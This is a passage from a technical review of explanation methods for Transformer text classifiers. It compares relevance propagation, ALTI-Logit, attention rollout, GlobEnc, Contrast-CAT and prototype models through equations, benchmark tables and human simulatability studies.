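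The RoBERTa results also cast doubt on the very low scores for attention. Attention weights from the last layer scored 0.56, level with Shapley sampling and well above random scores, at 0.436. Mersha and colleagues report 0.096 for attention and 0.689 for SHAP on tweets with XLM-R large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The gap may be largely due to the exact-rank rule and the choice of layers, since Zhou and colleagues gave credit for finding the marked words in any order.

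## Relevance propagation and other methods designed for Transformers

In the comparison by Mersha and colleagues, relevance propagation did badly on the largest encoders, but they used a general-purpose rule that ignores the Transformer's structure. Since 2022, researchers have written rules for Transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested two versions of relevance propagation and another method, ALTI-Logit, on a task where grammar determines which word should get the credit. All three beat the plain gradient on GPT-2 and Llama 3, but on BERT-base it did as well as the best of them.

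### How ALTI-Logit divides a logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method for models that predict the next word. It divides that word's logit among the tokens before it.

The method starts from the residual connections. Each Transformer layer has two blocks, self-attention and a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. A residual connection adds each block's output to the vector that went in. After $L$ layers, the vector at the last position is therefore a sum:

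$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^l$ is the attention output of layer $l$, and $m^l$ is its feed-forward output. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of $x^L$ with a learned vector $u_w$, so it is also a sum with one term per block.

Self-attention adds up one vector $T_j^l$ for each position $j$, so the attention terms can be split further by position. Position $j$ contributes $T_j^l \cdot u_w$ to the logit. To make this split, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as constants, even though they depend on the tokens. It does the same with the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by after subtracting the mean. The remaining operations are linear.

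A position is not the same as a word, since earlier layers have already mixed the vectors. ALTI-Logit estimates what share of each vector came from each input token and divides the contributions accordingly. In an example by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives

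$$10 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

The feed-forward terms count towards the logit but are not credited to any word, even though the vectors that the feed-forward layers process contain information from many words.

### Propagation rules for attention and layer normalisation

Relevance propagation starts from the same logit and works backwards through every neuron, including those in the feed-forward networks. If a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$, the relevance $R_j$ of each output flows back in proportion to what each input contributed:

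$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 6, of which 4 came from one input and 2 from another. If its relevance is 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. A residual connection is an addition, so the same rule divides the relevance between the block and the path around it. At an activation function, which has one input and one output, the relevance passes through unchanged.

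Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that relevance propagation needs special rules for attention and layer normalisation. They analysed gradient times input, which amounts to relevance propagation without those rules, and found that neither attention nor layer normalisation keeps the total relevance constant.

In layer normalisation, doubling every number in a vector also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input adds up to the effect of just such a uniform scaling, and the total almost vanishes:

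$$R_{\text{in}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v}\, R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is the total relevance at the output of the normalisation, $R_{\text{in}}$ the total that reaches its input, $v$ the variance of the incoming numbers, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only 0.001% of the total gets through. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel. BERT normalises after each residual addition, so the relevance cannot take a path around the normalisation.

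Attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the tokens. If a weight is 0.5 and a value is 8, their product is 4, but gradient times input assigns 4 to each factor, or 8 in total. In a complete attention head, the total can be too high or too low, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

Ali and colleagues simplify as ALTI-Logit does, by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. In the example, the value then gets all 4 and the weight gets nothing. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant by Achtibat and colleagues, gives 2 to each and passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the vectors $q$ and $k$ that produced it. AttnLRP can therefore give credit to a word whose only effect is to direct attention to another word, while a method with constant weights cannot.

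The rules are easy to program by stopping gradients from flowing through the constants and then computing gradient times input as usual. Arras and colleagues extended this trick to AttnLRP, and their version runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that works on the model's computation graph, so it does not depend on a particular architecture.

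To test their rules, Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a text with a placeholder and restored the originals, starting with the highest-scored. The measure is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, and high values are good:

| Method | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDb) | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
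| With constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| With constant standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| With both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Using both rules together beats gradient times input on all seven text datasets in the study. Most of the gain comes from the rule for layer normalisation, and on IMDb the attention rule alone makes the result slightly worse.

### A grammar task with a known answer

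Arras and colleagues used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. In "The key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to agree with "key", not "cabinets". They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only sentences where the model chose correctly. A grammar parser identified the subjects.

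The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. LRP stands for relevance propagation with constant attention weights.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
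| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, but they cannot explain why the best method depends on the model family. They did not run ALTI-Logit on BERT, which would have required a substantial redesign. Two of them had helped create AttnLRP, but this is unlikely to have skewed the comparison, since ALTI-Logit was clearly better on GPT-2.

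BERT's scores are not directly comparable with the others because its inputs are longer. Arras and colleagues suggest that this is due to different tokenizers, but a more important reason is surely that BERT receives the whole sentence, 30 tokens on average, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the 11 or so tokens before the verb.

The general methods were poorly represented. Gradient times input appeared only in its signed version, which had already done badly with BERT in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, and not in its L2 version. LIME, Shapley values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients were missing.

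Still, this is a stronger test than agreement with human opinion. When an explanation of a sentiment classifier disagrees with annotators, either the explanation is wrong or the classifier used different words than people would. The second possibility is much less likely here. A model that relied on the nearest noun would usually pick the wrong verb form, but the six models were right on 92 to 97% of the sentences, so they must have used the subject's number.

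However, the model may have relied on a word other than the subject. In "Many people have", the word "many" already shows that the verb should be plural. Ferrando and colleagues had dropped two sets of sentences for this reason, but Arras and colleagues report no such filter. BERT can also use clues after the verb, such as "their". An explanation that correctly pointed to one of these clues would receive a lower score.

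The benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. This metric averages 1 divided by the subject's position in the ranking. Arras and colleagues found that the benchmark always marked the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if it belonged to another verb. With the right subjects marked, the score was 0.81.

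The task is also very narrow. The answer is a single token in 85 to 97% of the sentences, so the test is weak evidence of whether a method can divide credit among, say, ten words that make a review negative. The task involves word prediction, while most comparisons in this field use classifiers.

### Attention rollout and GlobEnc

Attention rollout is an older and simpler attempt to follow information through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, much like Wu and Ong's attention tracing, but they make an allowance for residual connections. Before multiplying, they replace each matrix $W$, averaged over the heads, with

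$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This assumes that every token keeps half of its old content in every layer. In the earlier two-word example, tracing gave word A 0.29 and word B 0.71. If the marker token attends only to itself in the lower layer, rollout gives each word about 0.25 and leaves 0.50 with the marker. The assumed half thus removes nearly all of the difference between the words.

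Rollout's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.71 on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. But on a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for last-layer attention. In the restoration test by Ali and colleagues, rollout scored 0.713 on SST-2, far below gradient times input at 0.847.

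Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. It also ignores the output, as *AtMan* (2023) points out, so its scores are the same whether the output being explained is "positive" or "negative". Abnar and Zuidema add that in models like GPT-2, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, rollout favours the beginning of the text unless this is corrected. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as describing propagation through attention, not how the model's internal vectors change.

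GlobEnc keeps the multiplication across layers but puts better numbers into the matrices. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, build these numbers in four steps:

1. Multiply each attention weight by the transformed vector it applies to, and add up the results over the heads. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4.
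2. Add the token's old vector to its contribution to itself. This is the actual residual connection, in place of rollout's fixed half.
3. Apply both of the layer's normalisations to each contribution, using the standard deviation of the whole sum.
4. Take the length of each resulting vector as the matrix entry.

The feed-forward network is left out because it is nonlinear. Modarressi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the scores and the L2 norm of gradient times input. MNLI is a sentence-pair task similar to e-SNLI, and HateXplain consists of hateful and harmless posts.

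| Matrix entries | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with fixed half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Plus residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Plus second normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalisation makes the result much worse. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalisation multiplies a few entries of the vector by extreme learned weights, and that the extreme weights in one tend to be opposite to those in the other. They suspect that the two normalisations partly cancel each other out, so a method has to include both or neither.

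These correlations show that GlobEnc resembles a gradient method, which is only indirect evidence that it is faithful. A perfect score would mean that it ranks words exactly as gradient times input does, and that ranking can be computed directly with a single backward pass. Like rollout, GlobEnc cannot distinguish between classes, because it never uses the classifier's final layer. A later study of hate speech detectors tested GlobEnc on users.

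### Contrast-CAT

Contrast-CAT works with activations, the vectors that the network computes for each token in each layer. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compare these with the activations of a reference text that clearly does not belong to the class:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{l} \alpha_i^l \sum_k \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A_{ik}^l}\,\bigl(A_{ik}^l - R_{ik}^l\bigr)$$

$A_i^l$ is the activation of token $i$ in layer $l$, $R_i^l$ is the corresponding activation of the reference, and $\alpha_i^l$ is the token's average attention. The inner sum resembles Integrated Gradients with a single step and a real text as the baseline. For example, the references used to explain why BERT classified "It is very slow" as negative included "Exhilarating, funny and fun."

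The method repeats this with 30 references, which gives 30 sets of scores. For each set, it deletes the top-scoring words and discards the set if the class probability falls too little. It then averages the remaining sets.

Han and colleagues deleted 10 to 90% of the tokens and measured the average drop in probability. The drop should be large when deletion starts with the highest scores and small when it starts with the lowest. Among the rivals, AttCAT multiplies activations by gradients and attention, and TIS masks groups of tokens. The results for BERT-base are:

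| Method | SST-2: highest first | SST-2: lowest first | IMDb: highest first | IMDb: lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | 0.339 | 0.126 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.109 | 0.681 | 0.075 | 0.709 |
| Partial LRP | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0.364 | 0.134 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| TIS | 0.463 | 0.252 | 0.618 | 0.135 |
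| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

Contrast-CAT also performs best on the other models. On SST-2 with the highest scores first, it reaches 0.686 for RoBERTa, 0.636 for GPT-2 and 0.622 for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The next-best methods reach 0.524, 0.303 and 0.395, respectively.

Much of this lead comes from the selection step, which uses the same kind of deletion test as the evaluation. Averaged over four datasets, a bare version of Contrast-CAT scores 0.456 on BERT. Adding several references and attention weights raises this to 0.556, and adding selection raises it to 0.696. TIS averages 0.534, so without selection Contrast-CAT would lead it by only 0.022. Han and colleagues did not give the other methods a selection step.

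Attention times its gradient ranks words almost perfectly in reverse, since deleting its "least relevant" words does the most damage. With its scores reversed, it would get 0.681 for highest first and 0.109 for lowest first on SST-2, better than Contrast-CAT on both, and 0.709 and 0.075 on IMDb, only slightly worse. That looks like a sign error in the baseline. On GPT-2, AttCAT without its attention weights shows the same pattern on IMDb, with 0.042 for highest first and 0.703 for lowest first. On Llama-2, last-layer attention and rollout have identical drops on all five datasets, which is unlikely for two different formulas. There is therefore little reason to trust the large margins over these baselines.

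The comparison also does not show how Contrast-CAT performs against modern relevance propagation, because the versions it includes date from 2017 to 2021, before Ali and colleagues published their rules. Partial LRP comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used it to score attention heads and did not propagate relevance all the way to the input tokens.

### Do they beat general methods?

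Relevance propagation with adapted rules usually does, at least against gradients. The most useful direct comparison is by You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, because it also includes occlusion and Integrated Gradients. They deleted tokens from film reviews in both orders and compared BERT-base's output. The figures show how much better the output held up when the lowest-scored tokens went first, so high values are good:

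| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Occlusion is about as good as either form of relevance propagation on short reviews but much worse on long ones, as one would expect when many words are redundant, like "dull" and "awful" in the earlier example. Relevance propagation also takes much less computation, because it needs one forward and one backward pass however long the text is.

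You and colleagues nevertheless use occlusion as the ground truth in their main analysis. By that standard, constant attention weights are better than AttnLRP on short reviews (correlations of 0.52 and 0.22) and about equal on long ones (0.26 and 0.25). The deletion results for IMDb show why occlusion is a doubtful standard for long texts.

The very poor result for Integrated Gradients may be partly an artefact, because You et al. divide each text's scores by their sum, which reverses the ranking when the sum is negative.

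They also identify a weakness in relevance propagation, which, unlike occlusion and Integrated Gradients, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, AttnLRP splits the relevance of every product equally between its factors. If a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by multiplying 2 by 3 first, then 2, 3 and 4 get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6.

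Methods that rely on attention weights alone have a weaker record. Rollout beat Integrated Gradients here but lost clearly to gradient times input in the study by Ali and colleagues. None of these studies included LIME or Shapley values, so the only direct comparison with them is still the one by Mersha and colleagues, which used an unadapted rule.

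## Prototypes and word highlights in tests with people

Researchers can use simulatability tests, in which people predict a classifier's output, to evaluate both prototypes and word scores. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two such tests to compare a prototype model with LIME, two other methods and a combination of all four. Prototypes came first in one test when film reviews and income data were combined. On film reviews alone, no method had a significant effect.

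The text classifier was a hierarchical attention network, not a Transformer. It reads each sentence in both directions with an LSTM and combines the resulting word vectors using attention weights. It correctly classified 80.9% of test sentences from film reviews. In the income task, a small network used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

### The five explanations

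LIME showed participants five words with their weights. Anchor, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a rule such as "if these words are present, the prediction will almost certainly stay the same". The decision-boundary method looks for the fewest word changes that flip the prediction and shows them step by step. The composite showed these three explanations alongside a prototype explanation.

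The prototype model gives class $c$ the score

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p_k \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p_k \rVert^2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the vector that the network computes for the text $x$, and $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for the class. There were 40 per class for film reviews and 20 for the income task. The score is 1 if the text lies exactly on a prototype and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

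Suppose the squared distance is 0.2 to the nearest positive prototype and 0.9 to the nearest negative one. The scores are 0.82 and 0.41, so the model predicts "positive". The other 78 prototypes have no influence, whereas Proto-Trex adds up the contributions of all its prototypes. A single training text therefore explains the prediction more completely than it would for Proto-Trex. However, the appendix describes a layer of weights after the prototypes, which the formula leaves out, so the actual model may have been more complex.

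Participants saw the nearest prototype, the class score and up to six words with occlusion scores. Because the prototype explanation itself included word scores, the study cannot separate their effect from that of the example text.

The prototype layer also replaced the classifier's last layer, which slightly changed the accuracy on film reviews, to 80.6%. The prototype group presumably had to predict the new classifier's outputs, while the LIME group had to predict those of the original.

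### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's predictions. They then predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new texts, without being able to look back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The test measures the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

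In the counterfactual test, participants saw a text, its true label and the classifier's prediction, and had to predict the output for an altered version. One review, which the classifier had classified as negative, described "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The altered version changed this to "a crass and deliberate look". In the second round, participants also saw an explanation of the original prediction. LIME gave "cynical" a weight of −0.18, so a participant could reason that "crass" would probably have a similar effect.

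The most important design rule was to keep the explained examples separate from the test examples. LIME's explanation of the teenage boys review also listed a baseline of 0.54 and word weights that added up to −0.13, for a total of 0.41. A total below 0.5 means the classifier predicted "negative". If participants saw this explanation while predicting the classifier's label for the same review, they could read off the answer without understanding anything about the classifier. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

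Three other rules made the test stricter:

- Participants first made predictions without explanations, after seeing the same examples, which provided a baseline.
- The classifier was right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half, with positive and negative labels equally common in both halves. Otherwise, someone who judged every review correctly would have matched the classifier about 81% of the time. In the counterfactual test, the prediction changed for half of the altered texts.
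- Participants had to answer every question. If they could skip questions, a method whose rules apply to only a few texts might look better than it is.

### The effect on accuracy

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
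|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 effects are statistically significant: LIME on income data (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). Average accuracy in the counterfactual test was 63.1% before explanations, so the 9.5-point gain from prototypes would be useful if it were real. Hase and Bansal write that prototypes did well in this test on both film reviews and income data, but they do not give separate figures, so the size of the effect on text is unknown.

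Memory may explain why prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Some participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. In the counterfactual test they didn't have to, because the explanation was next to the question. The forward test may therefore have measured memory as much as the quality of the explanations.

One review shows how a prototype can help. The original read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the classifier labeled it positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. The prototype was a review of a film that "isn't a great movie" but is still acceptable, and the word scores highlighted "but" and "funny". Both words remained in the altered version, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. With prototypes or LIME, five of six answers were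 correct, up from three of six.

In the other example, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The prediction changed to negative, but only 7 of 13 answers were correct after explanations. The prototype praised a first-time director's handling of a screenplay and came with no important words, so participants could not tell which similarity mattered. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new sentence. The new sentence also barely makes sense, because the program that produced it swapped words for others with similar embeddings. People may find a classifier's reaction to real reviews easier or harder to predict.

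### How much 32 participants can show

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, with a different method and dataset each time, which made 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset. Most combinations therefore had only three or four people. The participants gave 2,166 answers in total, but answers from the same person are not independent. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both people and questions, so the intervals are wide. For prototypes on film reviews, the interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 13. The study could not detect a benefit from explanations on text, but this does not show that they fail.

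The number of comparisons weakens the positive results further. If none of the methods had any effect, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one significant result on average, and this study produced two. A strict correction for 20 tests would require a p-value below .0025, and neither result meets that threshold.

The results also don't show that prototypes are better than the other methods. In the counterfactual test, prototypes led LIME by 4.3 points, but the uncertainty of that difference is roughly ±14 points. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 philosophy paper, overlooks this problem when it argues that prototypes helped people more than if-then rules did because prototypes prompt a different kind of reasoning. Prototypes led Anchor, the method with the if-then rules, by only 3.9 points, with an uncertainty of about ±12, so there may be no difference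 to explain.

The study also had no control group that took the second round without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but people could also have improved because they were seeing the same questions again. In the counterfactual test, all five methods improved accuracy, by 6.1 points on average, and prototypes were only 3.5 points above that average. The average change in the forward test was 0.2 points, which suggests that practice did not have a large effect, but a control group was needed to confirm this.

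### Ratings and preferences

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, LIME had the highest average at 4.8, followed by the composite and prototypes at about 4.5 each, and Anchor and the decision-boundary method at 3.9. But LIME was not the most useful method, since it improved accuracy on these reviews by only 1.0 point.

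Hase and Bansal tested the connection more directly by checking whether people answered counterfactual questions more accurately when they had rated the explanation highly. They found no evidence of this. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest connection is still possible, but ratings are no substitute for the counterfactual test.

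This matters for interpreting a much larger study, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), which measured only preferences. It collected 4,970 responses from 455 crowd workers, who saw an input, the predicted class and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. The study covered images, text, audio and heart recordings, and compared explanation by example with LIME, SHAP, Anchor and two methods based on activations or gradients. All the classifiers were convolutional networks.

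For text, the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the study left out the last two methods. Workers chose LIME in 70.4% of the comparisons that included it, SHAP in 59.9%, examples in 43.7% and Anchor in 25.8%. In the other three domains, workers preferred examples instead, with 89.6% for images, 70.9% for audio and 84.8% for heart recordings. An average over all four domains would therefore wrongly suggest that people prefer examples for text classifiers.

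The examples were the training texts whose activations in the last convolutional layer were most similar to those of the input. They played no part in the prediction, so they were not prototypes in the strict sense. They were sometimes poor matches. For a tweet about cooking with a stepfather, the nearest texts were about jogging with a mother, shopping and a glee club party. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest texts can seem unrelated to the input, while the nearest images usually show a similar object in a similar position.

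LIME may have been popular partly because its display coloured the words and showed the expected probabilities. SHAP also scores words but used a different display, so the 10.5-point gap between them could reflect the displays more than the quality of the scores. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show which explanations appeal to non-experts, not which are superior. Workers never had to predict anything, so they could have preferred a misleading explanation that looked sensible.

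Later research still relies on such judgments. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate explanations of a fake-review detector. Participants rated explanations written by a language model higher than word highlights from relevance propagation for understandability, satisfaction and trust. But the researchers had instructed the language model to refer to the cues people look for in fake reviews, so its explanations can be convincing even if the detector relied on something else.

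### Later tests of understanding

LIME also showed no clear benefit on text when the model was a Transformer. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested 173 crowd workers on two classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews, one of them based on BERT. To avoid the memory problem, they inserted a test review without highlights after every two training reviews. They also let workers edit the reviews and see how the prediction changed. Workers predicted the BERT classifier's output correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with Integrated Gradients.

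Workers did benefit from a different kind of word score. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, highlighted words according to the linear model's weights and listed the 20 strongest words for each class. When workers later edited new reviews without this help, they lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 9.2 points for workers who had never seen explanations. People may thus learn more from a list that describes the classifier as a whole than from explanations of single predictions, although the list did not help them predict BERT's output.

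Random explanations are a useful control in such tests. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), crowd workers saw explanations for 40 film reviews and then predicted a classifier's output for 20 others. Their accuracy was 68% after LIME, 69% after attention weights and 75% after random explanations. The differences were not significant, but they give no reason to think the real explanations helped.

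Prototype models for text have had fewer tests of this kind. In two early studies, people chose the prototype that best matched a sentence, and their choices were compared with the model's. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduced this task with ProSeNet, and *ProtoryNet* (2020) used a similar one with 111 people, who agreed more often with ProtoryNet, which matches single sentences, than with ProSeNet. The task tests whether a model's similarity measure agrees with people's judgment, but not whether people can predict the model's output. Neither study included word highlights.

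Apart from a 2024 user study of hate-speech explanations, the most direct comparison on Transformers comes from Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*. They asked crowd workers to reproduce a model's decisions about the sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2) and about whether a passage answers a question (QNLI):

| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
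| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

These figures do not show that prototypes explain the model better, because the test breaks the most important rule of the 2020 study. In the published questionnaire, workers see five matched reviews with their labels alongside the review they have to judge. All five are positive, so a worker can copy the label. Random prototypes have mixed labels, which may explain why they did so badly.

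The groups also answered different questions. Participants who saw prototypes had to give the model's decision, while those who saw highlights had to say which sentiment the review expresses. Xie and colleagues also do not describe balancing the texts by whether the model was right. Their best model for SST-2 has an accuracy of 97%, so participants who judged the review correctly would nearly always match the model's decision. Because participants could reach the right answer in so many ways, a lead of 2.7 points over LIME means little.

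Examples have a clearer advantage when the goal is to notice a classifier's mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people either guess someone's profession from a short biography or estimate a person's income. On the biographies, participants were right 60.0% of the time on their own, 64.4% with a classifier's prediction and LIME highlights, and 71.2% with the prediction and the two nearest training texts. The classifier, a random forest that used word counts, was right on 62.5% of these cases. The researchers advise caution because the sample was small.

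The displays included the true profession for each training text as well as the classifier's prediction, so participants could see whether the classifier had failed on similar cases. A prototype display that shows only a text and its class would not reveal this. When participants had first judged a biography correctly and then saw a wrong prediction, they kept their correct answer in 15 of 20 cases with examples, but in only 7 of 17 with highlights. When the classifier had misjudged both examples, they kept their answer in 7 of 8 cases.

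Highlights sometimes succeed at this kind of task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that examples and highlights both reliably improved people's decisions. But better decisions don't necessarily mean that people understand the classifier better. A participant who overrules a wrong prediction makes a good decision, but in a simulation test the correct answer would have been the classifier's wrong prediction.

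Some researchers now replace the participants with language models, which makes simulation tests much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make their predictions without using the explanations. A language model, like a person, can judge a review's sentiment by itself, so balancing texts the classifier gets right with texts it gets wrong is at least as important here as in tests with people.

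## Hate speech and counter speech: a comparison of four families that includes prototypes

Böck and colleagues set out to compare one method from each of four families on Transformer classifiers: LIME for deletion, Integrated Gradients for gradients, GlobEnc for attention, and a network called ProtoTEx for prototypes. The classifiers had to detect counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hateful messages with facts, humour or insults. LIME performed best, though the evidence for its lead is thin. ProtoTEx did so badly that the researchers dropped it, but its failure was probably due more to how this network was set up than to prototypes in general.

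### Ten earlier studies without a clear winner

Böck and colleagues reviewed ten earlier studies and concluded that the best explanation method depends on the use case and the dataset. The three studies of BERT classifiers for sentiment and misogyny support this conclusion, since each recommended different methods. A study of an LSTM, in which six methods often contradicted each other, also supports it.

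The other six add little because most did not really compare explanation methods. Two used only one method, SHAP or LIME. Two developed prototype networks. One applied LIME and Integrated Gradients to hate speech detectors without recommending either, and one used LIME as a benchmark for a purpose-built attention classifier. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on about five comparisons that used different tests.

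The master's thesis behind the paper, Böck (2023), *Comparing Explainability Concepts for Transformer-based Language Models*, contains a longer version of the review. The thesis reports that in the hate speech study, LIME gave a repeated word the same score each time it occurred in a text, while the scores from Integrated Gradients varied with the context.

### How ProtoTEx works

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) designed ProtoTEx to detect propaganda in single sentences from news articles. It has the same main parts as Proto-Trex: an encoder, a prototype layer and a final linear layer. The prototype layer measures the squared distance from the encoded sentence $x$ to each of $m$ learned prototypes $p_j$ and normalises the results. The final layer has no constant term, so the prediction depends only on these distances.

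Two terms in the training objective keep prototypes and training texts close together:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \min_i \lVert p_j - x_i \rVert_2^2, \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_j \lVert x_i - p_j \rVert_2^2$$

$L_1$ is small when every prototype has at least one training text nearby, and $L_2$ is small when every training text has a prototype nearby. $L_1$ alone would not be enough, because it would be zero if all the prototypes coincided with the same training text, even though they would represent nothing else in the data.

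Propaganda detection has an awkward asymmetry. Loaded words or exaggeration can mark a sentence as propaganda, but harmless sentences have little in common except that they lack these features. Das and colleagues therefore used 19 prototypes for propaganda and a single "negative" prototype for everything else. Training alternates between two stages:

1. Move the prototypes closer to training texts of their own class, leaving the encoder as it is.
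2. Keep the prototypes still and adjust the encoder and the final layer, so that the network classifies correctly and each text moves closer to a prototype of its class.

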